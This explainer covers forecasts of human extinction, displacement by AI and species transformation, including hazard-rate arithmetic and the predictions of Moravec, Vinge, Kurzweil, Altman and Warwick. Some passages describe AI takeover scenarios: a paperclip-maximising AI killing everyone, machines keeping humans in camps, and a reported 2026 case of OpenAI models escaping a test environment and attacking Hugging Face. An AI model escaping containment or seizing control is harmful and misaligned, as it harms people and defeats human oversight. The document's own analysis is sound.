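# When might humans cease to exist as a distinct species? Forecasts, their reasoning and how they are tested

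## What would count as humans ceasing to exist as a distinct species?

Forecasts about the end of humanity estimate when *Homo sapiens* will die out, lose control of its future to machines, or turn into something else, or how likely that is. AI researchers, futurists, philosophers and professional forecasters make them, and their dates range from the present decade to many centuries from now. An essay in The Conversation puts the species at roughly 300,000 years old, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its age alone gives little reason to expect an end soon. The near dates mostly rest on technology: artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, and brain emulation or "uploading", the still speculative copying of a person's brain into software.

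For most of Western history, hardly anyone thought humans could go extinct. The philosopher Émile Torres gives two reasons in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025). Educated people believed in a "Great Chain of Being", a complete order of creation whose links could never be lost, and Christians expected the end of the world to lead to eternal life. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists refuted the first belief in the early 1800s, and the second declined among educated people soon afterwards.

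People often discuss human extinction without saying what they mean by it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Torres (2023) points out in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that the signatories may not all have meant the same event. Older predictions can be ambiguous too. The roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", which could mean that everyone is dead or only that humans are no longer in charge. Discover's *When Will Homo Sapiens Go Extinct?* discusses evolving into a new species in the same paragraph as pandemics and global catastrophes.

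### Four different events

*Extinction* means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, whether or not anything succeeds them. It is the easiest of the events to define, because in principle counting the people still alive would be enough to establish it.

*Displacement* means that machines replace humans as the main force deciding the future, though humans may still be alive, even numerous and comfortable. Predictions of displacement usually start from one of two thresholds in machine ability. The lower is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which The Conversation's essay describes as AI that can understand or learn any intellectual problem as a human can. OpenAI defines it economically, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might meet one of these definitions years before the other. The higher threshold is superintelligence, an AI system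 that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. In the usual story, which Torres (2025) sketches in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, engineers build a human-level system that improves itself repeatedly until it processes information millions of times faster than a brain does. Torres is sceptical of the catastrophe that usually follows in this story, and tells it only to examine the ethics. Reaching either threshold would not in itself be displacement, because people might still be able to overrule the system.

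*Transformation* means that genetic or machine alteration changes humans until their descendants no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. In a *species split*, only some people change that much, and the others stay as they are. The Conversation's essay presents a split as the most likely long-run outcome, arguing that some people will refuse enhancement on principle, however cheap it becomes, and will build an identity around being the "real humans".

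### What biologists mean by a species

Transformation and the split both depend on where one species stops and another begins, and biologists have no single rule for that. The best-known rule is Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, which defines a species as a group of populations that interbreed, or could, and are reproductively isolated from other groups. *Harmonizing hybridization dissonance in conservation* illustrates it with an old example. Horses and donkeys look more alike than some dog breeds do, but they count as two species because their offspring, the mule, is infertile, whereas the dog breeds all belong to one species.

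By Mayr's rule, people who merged with machines, as some predict, would still be *Homo sapiens*, however different they became. Someone with a brain implant can have children with someone who has none, and the children don't inherit the implant. Such people would become a separate species only if they could no longer have fertile children with everyone else, and changes to inherited genes are much more likely to cause that than implants are.

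Interbreeding also fails as a test across time, because nobody can check whether a woman alive today could have had children with a man who lived half a million years ago. Where one population changes slowly into another, biologists divide the line of descent by anatomy and, if DNA survives, by genes. Once the later members differ enough from the earlier ones, biologists give them a new name and count the older species as gone, even though no population died out. They call this pseudoextinction or phyletic extinction. Its date is partly a naming decision, because no mother belonged to a different species from her child. A lineage can also branch while the older species survives, as happened when polar bears descended from brown bears.

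E. Wiley's rival definition works better for such histories. It treats a species as a single lineage that keeps its own identity and has its own historical fate. But *Novel Approaches for Species Concepts and Delimitation in Polyploids and Hybrids* points out that it gives no measure of how far two lineages must diverge before they count as two species. There are many others; *Species evolution* cites a count of 24 distinct species concepts.

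Neanderthals are the obvious test case. Biologists have unusually good anatomical and molecular data on them, and know that they interbred with *Homo sapiens*. *Delineating species in the speciation continuum* takes that gene flow as grounds for putting both in one species, and adds that the decision has an ethical side on which non-scientists might have a say. *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene* rejects fertility as the test and treats Neanderthals as a lineage of their own, because the two lineages kept their distinct anatomy over a long period despite interbreeding. If specialists can disagree about a population whose bones and genes they have studied, then a prediction that people will "no longer be *Homo sapiens*" by 2300 can't be scored unless the forecaster says in advance which test applies.

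### Dying out with and without successors

Torres sorts extinctions into at least six types by what comes afterwards. Three matter most for arguments about AI. In *terminal* extinction, the species disappears for good, as the dodo did. In *final* extinction, it also leaves no successors. In *normative* extinction, there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If an AI system with badly chosen goals killed everyone and went on making paperclips for ever, the extinction would be terminal but not final, because the AI system would itself be a successor. It would also be normative for anyone who thinks a paperclip-maker lacks whatever gives the future its value.

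Even these terms are not used consistently. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* is a post advertising a survey by Torres. A reply in the comments explaining the survey includes the absence of successors in the definition of "terminal" extinction, but Torres's 2023 article includes it only in "final" extinction. The same reply uses "phyletic extinction" to mean *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species, which is close to the biologists' sense.

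The word "human" causes as much confusion as "extinction" does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that, under Bostrom's definition, an AI system could kill every person alive and replace them without causing "human extinction". Torres also argues that many prominent people who warn of extinction care little whether *Homo sapiens* itself survives. The ambiguity does not depend on this claim about motives, which is contestable and which Torres grants does not fit all the signatories of the 2023 statement.

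Definitions can also err in the other direction, by implying that humanity has ended while people are still alive. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman able to feed themselves but unable to rebuild the population. She thinks humanity would be over in both cases, even though the species would still exist. She would define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On that definition, a world containing only uploads would be without humanity, even if the uploads could do everything people did. Bostrom's definition implies the opposite.

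Many studies use the term *existential catastrophe* instead of "extinction". It means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though studies define the collapse differently. The philosopher Toby Ord's typology has three main types, one of which is extinction, according to EA Forum's *Human extinction*. Bostrom's examples include a small population barely surviving in misery. Because existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, its probability can't be lower than that of extinction, and reading it as the chance that everybody dies will tend to overstate that chance.

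### A worked example: the year 2200

Suppose that in 2200 most people live as uploads or in heavily altered bodies, and AI systems run the economy. Ten million unaltered humans remain, perhaps in the kind of protected communities that The Conversation's essay compares to the Amish. Several forecasters now want to know whether the predictions they made long ago came true.

| Prediction | True in 2200? | What decides it |
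|---|---|---|
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | No | Ten million members are alive |
| Final extinction, in Torres's sense | No | Members are alive, and there are successors too |
| Displacement | Probably | Whether humans can still overrule the AI systems |
| Transformation of the whole species | No | Ten million people have not changed |
| Split into two species | Depends on the alterations | Whether altered and unaltered people can have fertile children together |
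| End of humanity, as Bostrom defines it | No | Uploads and AI systems are intelligent and come from Earth |
| End of humanity, as Finneron-Burns defines it | No, if the ten million flourish | Whether unaltered people still have reason, culture and good lives |
| Existential catastrophe | Disputed | Whether the new order counts as a collapse or as progress |

A fall to ten million people would clearly not be extinction. Ten million is only about an eighth of one per cent of today's population, but a species needs far fewer to keep going. Torres cites estimates of between 150 and 40,000 for the minimum viable population, the number below which a species has too little genetic diversity to persist. Ten million is 250 times the upper figure.

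Displacement is hard to judge because machines could run the economy without deciding the future. If a parliament of unaltered humans could still switch them off, the prediction would be false. If uploads own the AI systems and give them orders, whether machines have displaced humans depends on whether uploads count as humans or machines, which is a question of definition rather than measurement. Uploads also do not breed, so Mayr's rule cannot be applied to decide whether they have split from humans. The Conversation's essay describes uploading as leaving the animal kingdom altogether.

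Suppose that, in this story, AI systems take over the main decisions in 2090, altered and unaltered people can no longer have children together by 2150, and the last unaltered human dies in 2400. Three people who predicted displacement in 2090, a split in 2150 and extinction in 2400 would all be exactly right. Their dates would span 310 years, though they never disagreed about what would happen. Some of the spread in published dates probably also arises because forecasters are dating different events.

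Forecasters can disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, two groups answered the same question about displacement, and their median dates were 2045 and 2450. A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2450 therefore puts half the probability on earlier years and half on later years or never. Studies of this sort often recruit *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, but that record covers questions that resolve much sooner than one about 2450.

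### Timing and value

People can agree on when humans will cease to exist as a distinct species and still disagree about whether that would be bad. Some look forward to machine successors. Moravec described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017, speculatively, that people should engineer their own extinction if the planet's resources could then support artificial creatures with better lives. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

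Even people who think extinction would be bad disagree about why. Torres separates *going extinct*, the process, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. In one of Torres's hypothetical cases, an AI system persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years without anyone being killed. People who locate all the harm in the process, as Torres largely does, and people who count the loss of future generations would date this extinction to the same year, but the first group would find nothing bad in it and the second would consider it a colossal tragedy.

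## How does a probability turn into a date such as 2050 or 2500?

Researchers usually ask forecasters for the chance that something will happen by a deadline, most often 2100, but headlines give a year. To convert the probability into a year, somebody has to assume how the danger changes over time, which an answer like "20% by 2100" doesn't specify. Two people who give that answer can have median dates centuries apart, or one of them may have no median date.

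### If the danger is the same every year

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that the event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. If *h* is 1%, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving one year, 0.99 × 0.99 of surviving two, and 0.99 multiplied by itself T times of surviving T years. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, an economics paper on extinction risk and impatience, use this year-by-year version. If the danger acts continuously instead of once a year, the chance of surviving T years becomes e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. So:

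probability that the event happens within T years = 1 − e^(−hT)

The median date arrives when this probability reaches one half. Solving for T gives:

median wait = ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h

A quick way to do this is to divide 70 by the yearly risk in per cent.

Counting from 2026, a median of 2050 is 24 years away and implies a constant hazard of about 2.9% a year. The same hazard gives an 88% chance by 2100. A median of 2500 implies a hazard of only about 0.15% a year and a 10% chance by 2100.

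A probability for a fixed date can also be converted into an annual risk and a median wait. If one hypothetical forecaster, Ruth, gives 20% by 2100 and another, Omar, gives 2%, Ruth's forecast works out at 0.30% a year and a median wait of 230 years, and Omar's at 0.027% a year and a median wait of more than 2,500 years.

| Probability by 2100 | Yearly risk | Median date | Probability within 1,000 years |
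|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.9% | 2050 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.94% | 2100 | almost 100% |
| 20% (Ruth) | 0.30% | about 2256 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 2500 | 77% |
| 2% (Omar) | 0.027% | about 4565 | 24% |

Omar sounds unworried because his median is so remote, but he gives almost a one-in-four chance within a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports a similar view among some actual sceptics of AI risk, who see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years.

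A late median date can also imply a fair amount of early risk. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. He shows that under any constant rate, the probability that it has ended reaches 5% after 1/13.5 of the median wait and 95% after about 4.3 times the median wait. At a constant rate, a forecast with a median of 2500 therefore implies a 5% probability by 2061 and doesn't reach 95% until after the year 4000.

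Distant dates are also very sensitive to rounding. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which estimates extinction risk from the number of people born so far, gives the risk as roughly 0.2% a year and as 13% by the end of the century. Counted from 2016, the 13% figure works out to 0.166% a year. Rounding that rate to 0.2% moves the median extinction date about seventy years earlier, from about 2434 to about 2363.

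### If the danger stops

There is no strong reason to expect a constant hazard. The risk from a new technology might be near zero until somebody builds it, high for a while, and low again once people have learned to manage it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) allows for this with a formula in which the chance of surviving to a given date is e raised to minus the total hazard up to that date. The median date is when that total reaches 0.69. The total always gets there eventually if the hazard is constant, however small, but it may never do so if the hazard falls away.

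Suppose a third forecaster, Helen, thinks extinction can happen only during the transition to superintelligence, and gives it a 20% chance in total. Her accumulated hazard rises to 0.22 during the transition and stays there. If the transition is over by 2100, her probability of extinction is 20% by 2100 and still 20% by 3000 or any later year. It never reaches 50%, so she has no median date.

Helen is at least as worried as the other two. If she expects the transition in the 2030s, she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that everyone will be dead within about fifteen years. But ranking the three by median date would put her last, behind Omar, whose probability by 2100 is a tenth of hers.

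Growiec and Prettner's own illustration has the same structure. They ask whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals conflict with human welfare, and, if they don't at first, whether the AI fails to correct its goals when circumstances change. A 50% chance at each step gives a 19% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. If the outcome after a takeover is good, humans survive indefinitely, leaving aside dangers unrelated to AI. Growiec and Prettner present these inputs as illustrations, not estimates, because as far as they know nobody has asked experts for the probability of each step.

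They also point out that any constant background risk, however small, makes extinction certain in the end. This technically gives Helen a median date again, but a useless one. If survivors of the transition face a one-in-a-million risk each year from hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, her median is about 470,000 years away. That date depends mostly on the background risk, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about her view of AI.

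The "time of perils" falls between Ruth's constant risk and Helen's single transition. It is a period of high risk that lasts some centuries and then gives way to safety. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, sets out the arithmetic, with 20% a century as its example of a pessimistic view. At that rate, the total risk passes one half after about 3.1 centuries. If the perilous period lasts four centuries, the median date is about 2337. If it lasts three, and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, the median is about the year 4700, although the probability by 2300 is the same either way. The paper argues that the evidence for such a drop is weak. If that is right, forecasters who rely on later safety, as Helen does, need to justify the safety as well as the danger.

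### If the danger starts late or grows

Some forecasters think the danger has not started yet. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction, so it sets that risk at zero until the capability exists and constant afterwards. If the probability of extinction by 2100 stays the same, a later start makes the median date earlier. Suppose Omar keeps his 2% by 2100 but thinks the danger begins only in 2050. He then has to fit the same probability into 50 years instead of 74, which raises his yearly risk after 2050 and moves his median date about eight centuries earlier, from about 4565 to about 3766.

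If the yearly risk grows, the expected date comes much sooner. In Sotos's model, the yearly risk is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation multiplied by the chance that any one of them does so in a year. If a fixed number gives a median wait of 600 years before civilisation ends, growth of 1% a year in that number cuts the wait to about 190 years. Sotos warns that the number can't grow like this for long without becoming absurd, so the calculation is only a guide to the next few centuries.

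A growing hazard also brings forecasters' dates closer together. If Ruth and Omar keep their 20% and 2% by 2100, but each of their hazards grows by 2% a year, Ruth's median becomes about 2148 and Omar's about 2264. The gap between them is about 116 years, compared with some 2,300 under constant rates. A published date of 2264 might therefore come from someone who gives 20% by 2100 or from someone who gives 2%, depending on how they assume the hazard changes.

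If a forecaster has given both a probability and a date, it is safer to use each as given than to convert one into the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study in which one group gave a median date of 2045 for displacement and a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Assuming a constant yearly risk, that 20% would convert to a median date of about 2260, which can't replace the group's own date for displacement.

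### Most likely year, median and conditional date

A forecaster with a complete curve of probabilities can truthfully give several different years. One is the *most likely year*, or mode, which is the single year with the highest probability. Under a constant hazard it falls well before the median, because the event can happen in a given year only if it has not happened already, which makes each year slightly less likely than the one before. Ruth's most likely year is therefore the first year of her forecast, although her median is 2256.

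Forecasts about AI show a smaller version of the same gap. In *broad timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, because a long tail of later years makes it later, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks no single number can summarize this forecast. He adds that most people hear a named year as a deadline and may start complaining if it passes and nothing has happened.

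Kokotajlo's forecasts have already caused confusion of this sort. He led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about the arrival of superintelligence. When his group, the AI Futures Project, updated its forecasts, newspapers reported a large delay, one of them under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The headline also treated a date for a level of machine ability as a date for the end of humanity.

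A *conditional date* is an estimate of when an event will happen if it happens at all. Helen has no median date for extinction, but she might still say that extinction, if it comes, will probably come by 2040. Anyone who quotes "2040" without the "if" makes it sound as though she expects extinction within fifteen years, when she actually thinks it unlikely.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a real example. The median expert on its panel saw an 80% chance that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the panel's forecast is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Removing the condition therefore moves the median from 2050 to somewhere in the late 2050s. With Helen's 20%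 chance, there is no median date without the condition, because the probability never reaches 50%.

### What a group's median can hide

For a group forecast, somebody must also combine the members' answers. Imagine nine forecasters who each give a median date for extinction. Five answer 2040, 2060, 2090, 2150 and 2400, and the other four answer "never". The middle answer is 2400, so that is the group's median, although only one member gave a date near it. If that member switches to "never", the group has no median date. If the organisers discard the "never" answers because they are not years, the median falls to 2090. Likewise, almost half the group behind the 2023 study's median of 2450 for displacement could have answered "never".

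Averaging the years is worse, because a single "never" or one huge number can make the average meaningless. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In one question, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few respondents had typed in enormous numbers.

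Averaging probabilities for a fixed year avoids this, but the average can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. He recommends showing the spread of answers. He also recommends giving at least two points on the combined curve, such as the years by which the group sees a 20% and an 80% chance, instead of the median year alone.

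The date also depends on how the question is worded. The survey asked half of its respondents for a year and the other half for a probability. On when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the first group's median answer for the year with a 50% chance was 20 years away. The second group's median probability for the next 40 years was 50%. The even-odds date was therefore either 20 or 40 years away, depending on the wording, before anyone fitted a curve or assumed a hazard rate.

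## What dates did earlier futurists give, and what has become of their predictions?

Futurists writing before 2020 usually named a year or a range of years without giving a probability. Eight come up repeatedly: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the astronomer Martin Rees, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the scientist James Lovelock and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Most of them predicted when humans would be displaced or merge with machines. None committed to a year by which every human would be dead, though one press report of a talk by Warwick comes close.

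Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil based their predictions on the falling price of computing, which can be measured. Moravec explained his calculations in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

### From the retina to the 2020s

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, excerpted on organism.earth, Moravec expects machines to become as complex as people "within the next century". He was more specific ten years later in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), where he estimates how much computing it would take to do a brain's work, then asks when that much would be cheap. He starts with the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job.

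1. The retina covers about a million small patches of the image and checks each one about ten times a second for edges and movement. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all of it computes as densely as the retina does, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.
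4. A machine as able as a person makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person. Moravec suggests $1,000 for its "brain".
5. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, personal computers managed a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. They therefore had to improve about a millionfold, which is 20 doublings.

The general formula is:

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(power needed / power available)

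Moravec reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, twenty doublings from 1997 would end in 2037, 2027 and about 2017. He concluded that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, which fits the 18-month rate better than the 12-month rate of the late 1990s.

The third step is the weakest. Moravec allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions a second, and concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating what efficient programs would need to imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time. As a check, he points to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a whole brain,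 and he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction independently, so the comparison is weak support.

### What a hundredfold error does to the date

If the brain needs 100 times as much computing power as Moravec thought, his predicted date slips by ten years, because a factor of 100 is only about 6.6 doublings at 18 months each. The table applies his method to three estimates of the brain's computing power, starting from 100 MIPS in 1997.

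| Power needed to match a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10 billion MIPS | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over his career. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting it at 1 trillion operations a second in the early 1970s, by counting the brain's switching operations. In his 1988 book he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than the retina's, and got 100 trillion. Between the two books he also lowered the target price from $10,000 to $1,000, so the target required 100 times as much computing per dollar. His predicted date hardly changed,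 from "about 2020 or 2030" to about 2030, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than before.

Much larger errors do matter. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which might leave the machines short by a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes 15 years to close and the second takes 50. Vinge doubted that the trend would last long enough to close the larger gap. He thought engineers might become unable to manage the complexity of chip designs, in which case hardware performance would level off and the singularity might never come.

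An error in the assumed doubling time of computing power can easily outweigh an error in the estimate of the brain's capacity. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, enough to delay the date by more than eleven years if computing power doubles every 18 months. But Kurzweil assumed it would double every year, so he expected a personal computer to reach his figure by about 2020, slightly before Moravec's date. Personal computers in 2020 fell far short of that figure.

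### Why cheap hardware does not date the replacement

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up better, and was about right on the amount of computing power and the decade. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 (roughly $900 in 1998 money), has a rated peak of about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is loose because peak arithmetic on a graphics card differs from the general-purpose instructions he was counting, and the price leaves out the rest of the computer.

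In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's and about 5,000 MIPS of computing power, which owners could program for almost any simple chore. The small robot vacuum cleaners he also predicted did arrive. Desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but nobody was selling the general-purpose robot that year. His next prediction, a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040, is still open.

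According to the article, if hardware were not enough, engineers would eventually find an animal or human skill that robots couldn't manage even with the computing power of a whole brain, and this would count against his approach. The lack of a lizard-level robot is weak evidence of this kind, but it doesn't refute him, because the delay might have come from a shortage of money and engineers, or from the cost of good mechanical hands.

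Vinge also based his date on hardware, but he expected the software to take longer. He thought writing it would involve "lots of false starts", so thinking machines would arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, held that the computers of the early 1970s were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, the price of computing is of little use for predicting the date.

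Having powerful computers also doesn't mean using them for AI. Moravec reports that computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because researchers' budgets shrank as fast as prices did. His first forecasts had already gone wrong for this reason, since they depended on large efforts that never took place. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce a machine with the brain's power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he was saying about 20 years, if people tried as hard as they did in the weapons laboratories. In 1998 he made the opposite mistake, assuming that nobody would use a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. AI companies have since spent far more than that on computers to train single systems.

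Even if robots outperformed people at everything, it would still be unclear when displacement happens. Moravec pictures companies with no human employees or investors, and humans living like comfortable retirees, but he also gives humans a "pivotal role" in writing the laws that govern those companies. If humans could enforce such laws, they would still be in charge. *Robots* (1999), a summary of his book *Robot* in The Futurist, describes companies that humans own only in name and people perhaps kept like animals in a nature reserve, which is much closer to displacement. Both versions are part of the same forecast that robots will surpass humans by 2050.

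Moravec forecast that robots would match humans by 2040 and eventually "render us extinct in our present form", according to a 1995 *Wired* article recorded in a predictions database at Elon University. The database labels this a paraphrase, so the words are the interviewer's. In the publisher's summary of Moravec (1999), *Robot*, many people choose to become "ex humans" by uploading themselves into computers, so his forecast also doesn't require anyone to die. The 2040 date is for the robots' intelligence, and he gave no year for the last unaltered human.

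### The singularity and the merger

In his 1993 abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the text, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

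Vinge's date is for superhuman intelligence, and he reached it by extrapolating a trend in hardware. He expects the human era to end soon after, perhaps within a month or two or even a day or two, but says he has "only analogies" for that stage, chiefly the rise of humans over other animals. Physical extinction is "one possibility" in his account. Others include a world where beings roughly equivalent to humans survive as parts of larger minds.

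Vernor Vinge gave calendar years for his forecast because a colleague had told him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was. One miss can't refute a claim that something is more likely than not, but it shows that people have expected this event within a working lifetime since at least the 1960s.

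Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes a world in 2099 with no clear distinction left between humans and computers. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that AI will reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers will essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil's method, according to the archived encyclopaedia entry *Technological singularity*, is to trace exponential growth back from microchips through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical computers, then project it forward until the combined power of all computers exceeds that of all human brains. He expects superhuman AI at about the same time.

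Neither of the dates he gave in 2005 has arrived. Other people have scored his many shorter-range predictions, but those scores are little help in judging the 2045 prediction, which requires people to change as well as machines. Even if that change happened on schedule, the merged humans would probably still be *Homo sapiens* by the interbreeding test.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman writes that "most guesses" in Silicon Valley fall between 2025 and 2075 for the year in which humans and machines merge or, failing that, the year in which AI or a genetically enhanced species surpasses humans. The range is often attributed to him as a forecast, but he was reporting what other people thought. He offers no calculation and notes only that computing power and the number of AI researchers were both growing exponentially. He thought the merger had already begun, with phones and social media,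 and that humans would either manage it successfully or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

Altman's prediction of a merger between humans and machines is hard to prove wrong, because he allows that it might mean electrodes in the brain or just everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. In the second sense, the merger could be well under way in 2026 without any change to the species.

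Altman has since come closer to saying that the event has arrived. In a later essay, according to TechRadar, he wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that the merger happens slowly. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports this alongside the news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI was able to shut them down. By that account, humans could still overrule the machines, so displacement had not happened. Vinge's range runs to 2030, but his test is harder to apply because he called superhuman intelligence the "essence" of the singularity without saying how to measure it.

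### Warwick, Lovelock and Harari

The dates attributed to Warwick vary between news reports. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'* for *The Independent*, reported Warwick's prediction to the British Association that a computer would match some human thinking abilities within 50 years and that machines could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. Tech Monitor, citing the *Daily Telegraph* on a talk at the association's annual conference, reported his prediction that robots would be as intelligent as humans within 15 years and could decide to destroy the human race soon after. If both reports covered the same talk, the press drew dates of about 2010 and 2100 from it.

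*Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) argues that humans dominate because they are the most intelligent species, that machines will match them "in the not too distant future" and later far exceed them, and that people will depend too heavily on networks and automated weapons to switch the machines off. The article gives no year, but the blurb for Warwick's book *March of the Machines*, published that week, predicted robots with the brainpower of cats within five years and robots more intelligent than humans within ten to fifty. No robot came near a cat's brainpower by the first deadline, 2002. The second range ends in 2047.

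The year 2050 comes from a chapter of *In the Mind of the Machine*, a revised edition. In the chapter, which a mailing-list post by Fehlinger (1999) quotes at length, machines rule and keep some humans as labourers in camps, while a few wild humans hide underground. Humans are brutally displaced, but the species survives. Andrew (1999), reviewing the book, describes the chapter as a "worst-case" scenario, so it isn't quite a forecast.

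Andrew found two problems with Warwick's argument. Warwick mostly treats intelligence as the power to dominate, so it follows almost by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate. He also compares a machine with a lone human brain, but in a real struggle humans and loyal machines would work together against the rebellious ones. The second objection affects the date, because if people have comparable machines on their side, a machine more intelligent than any person could exist for a long time before any takeover.

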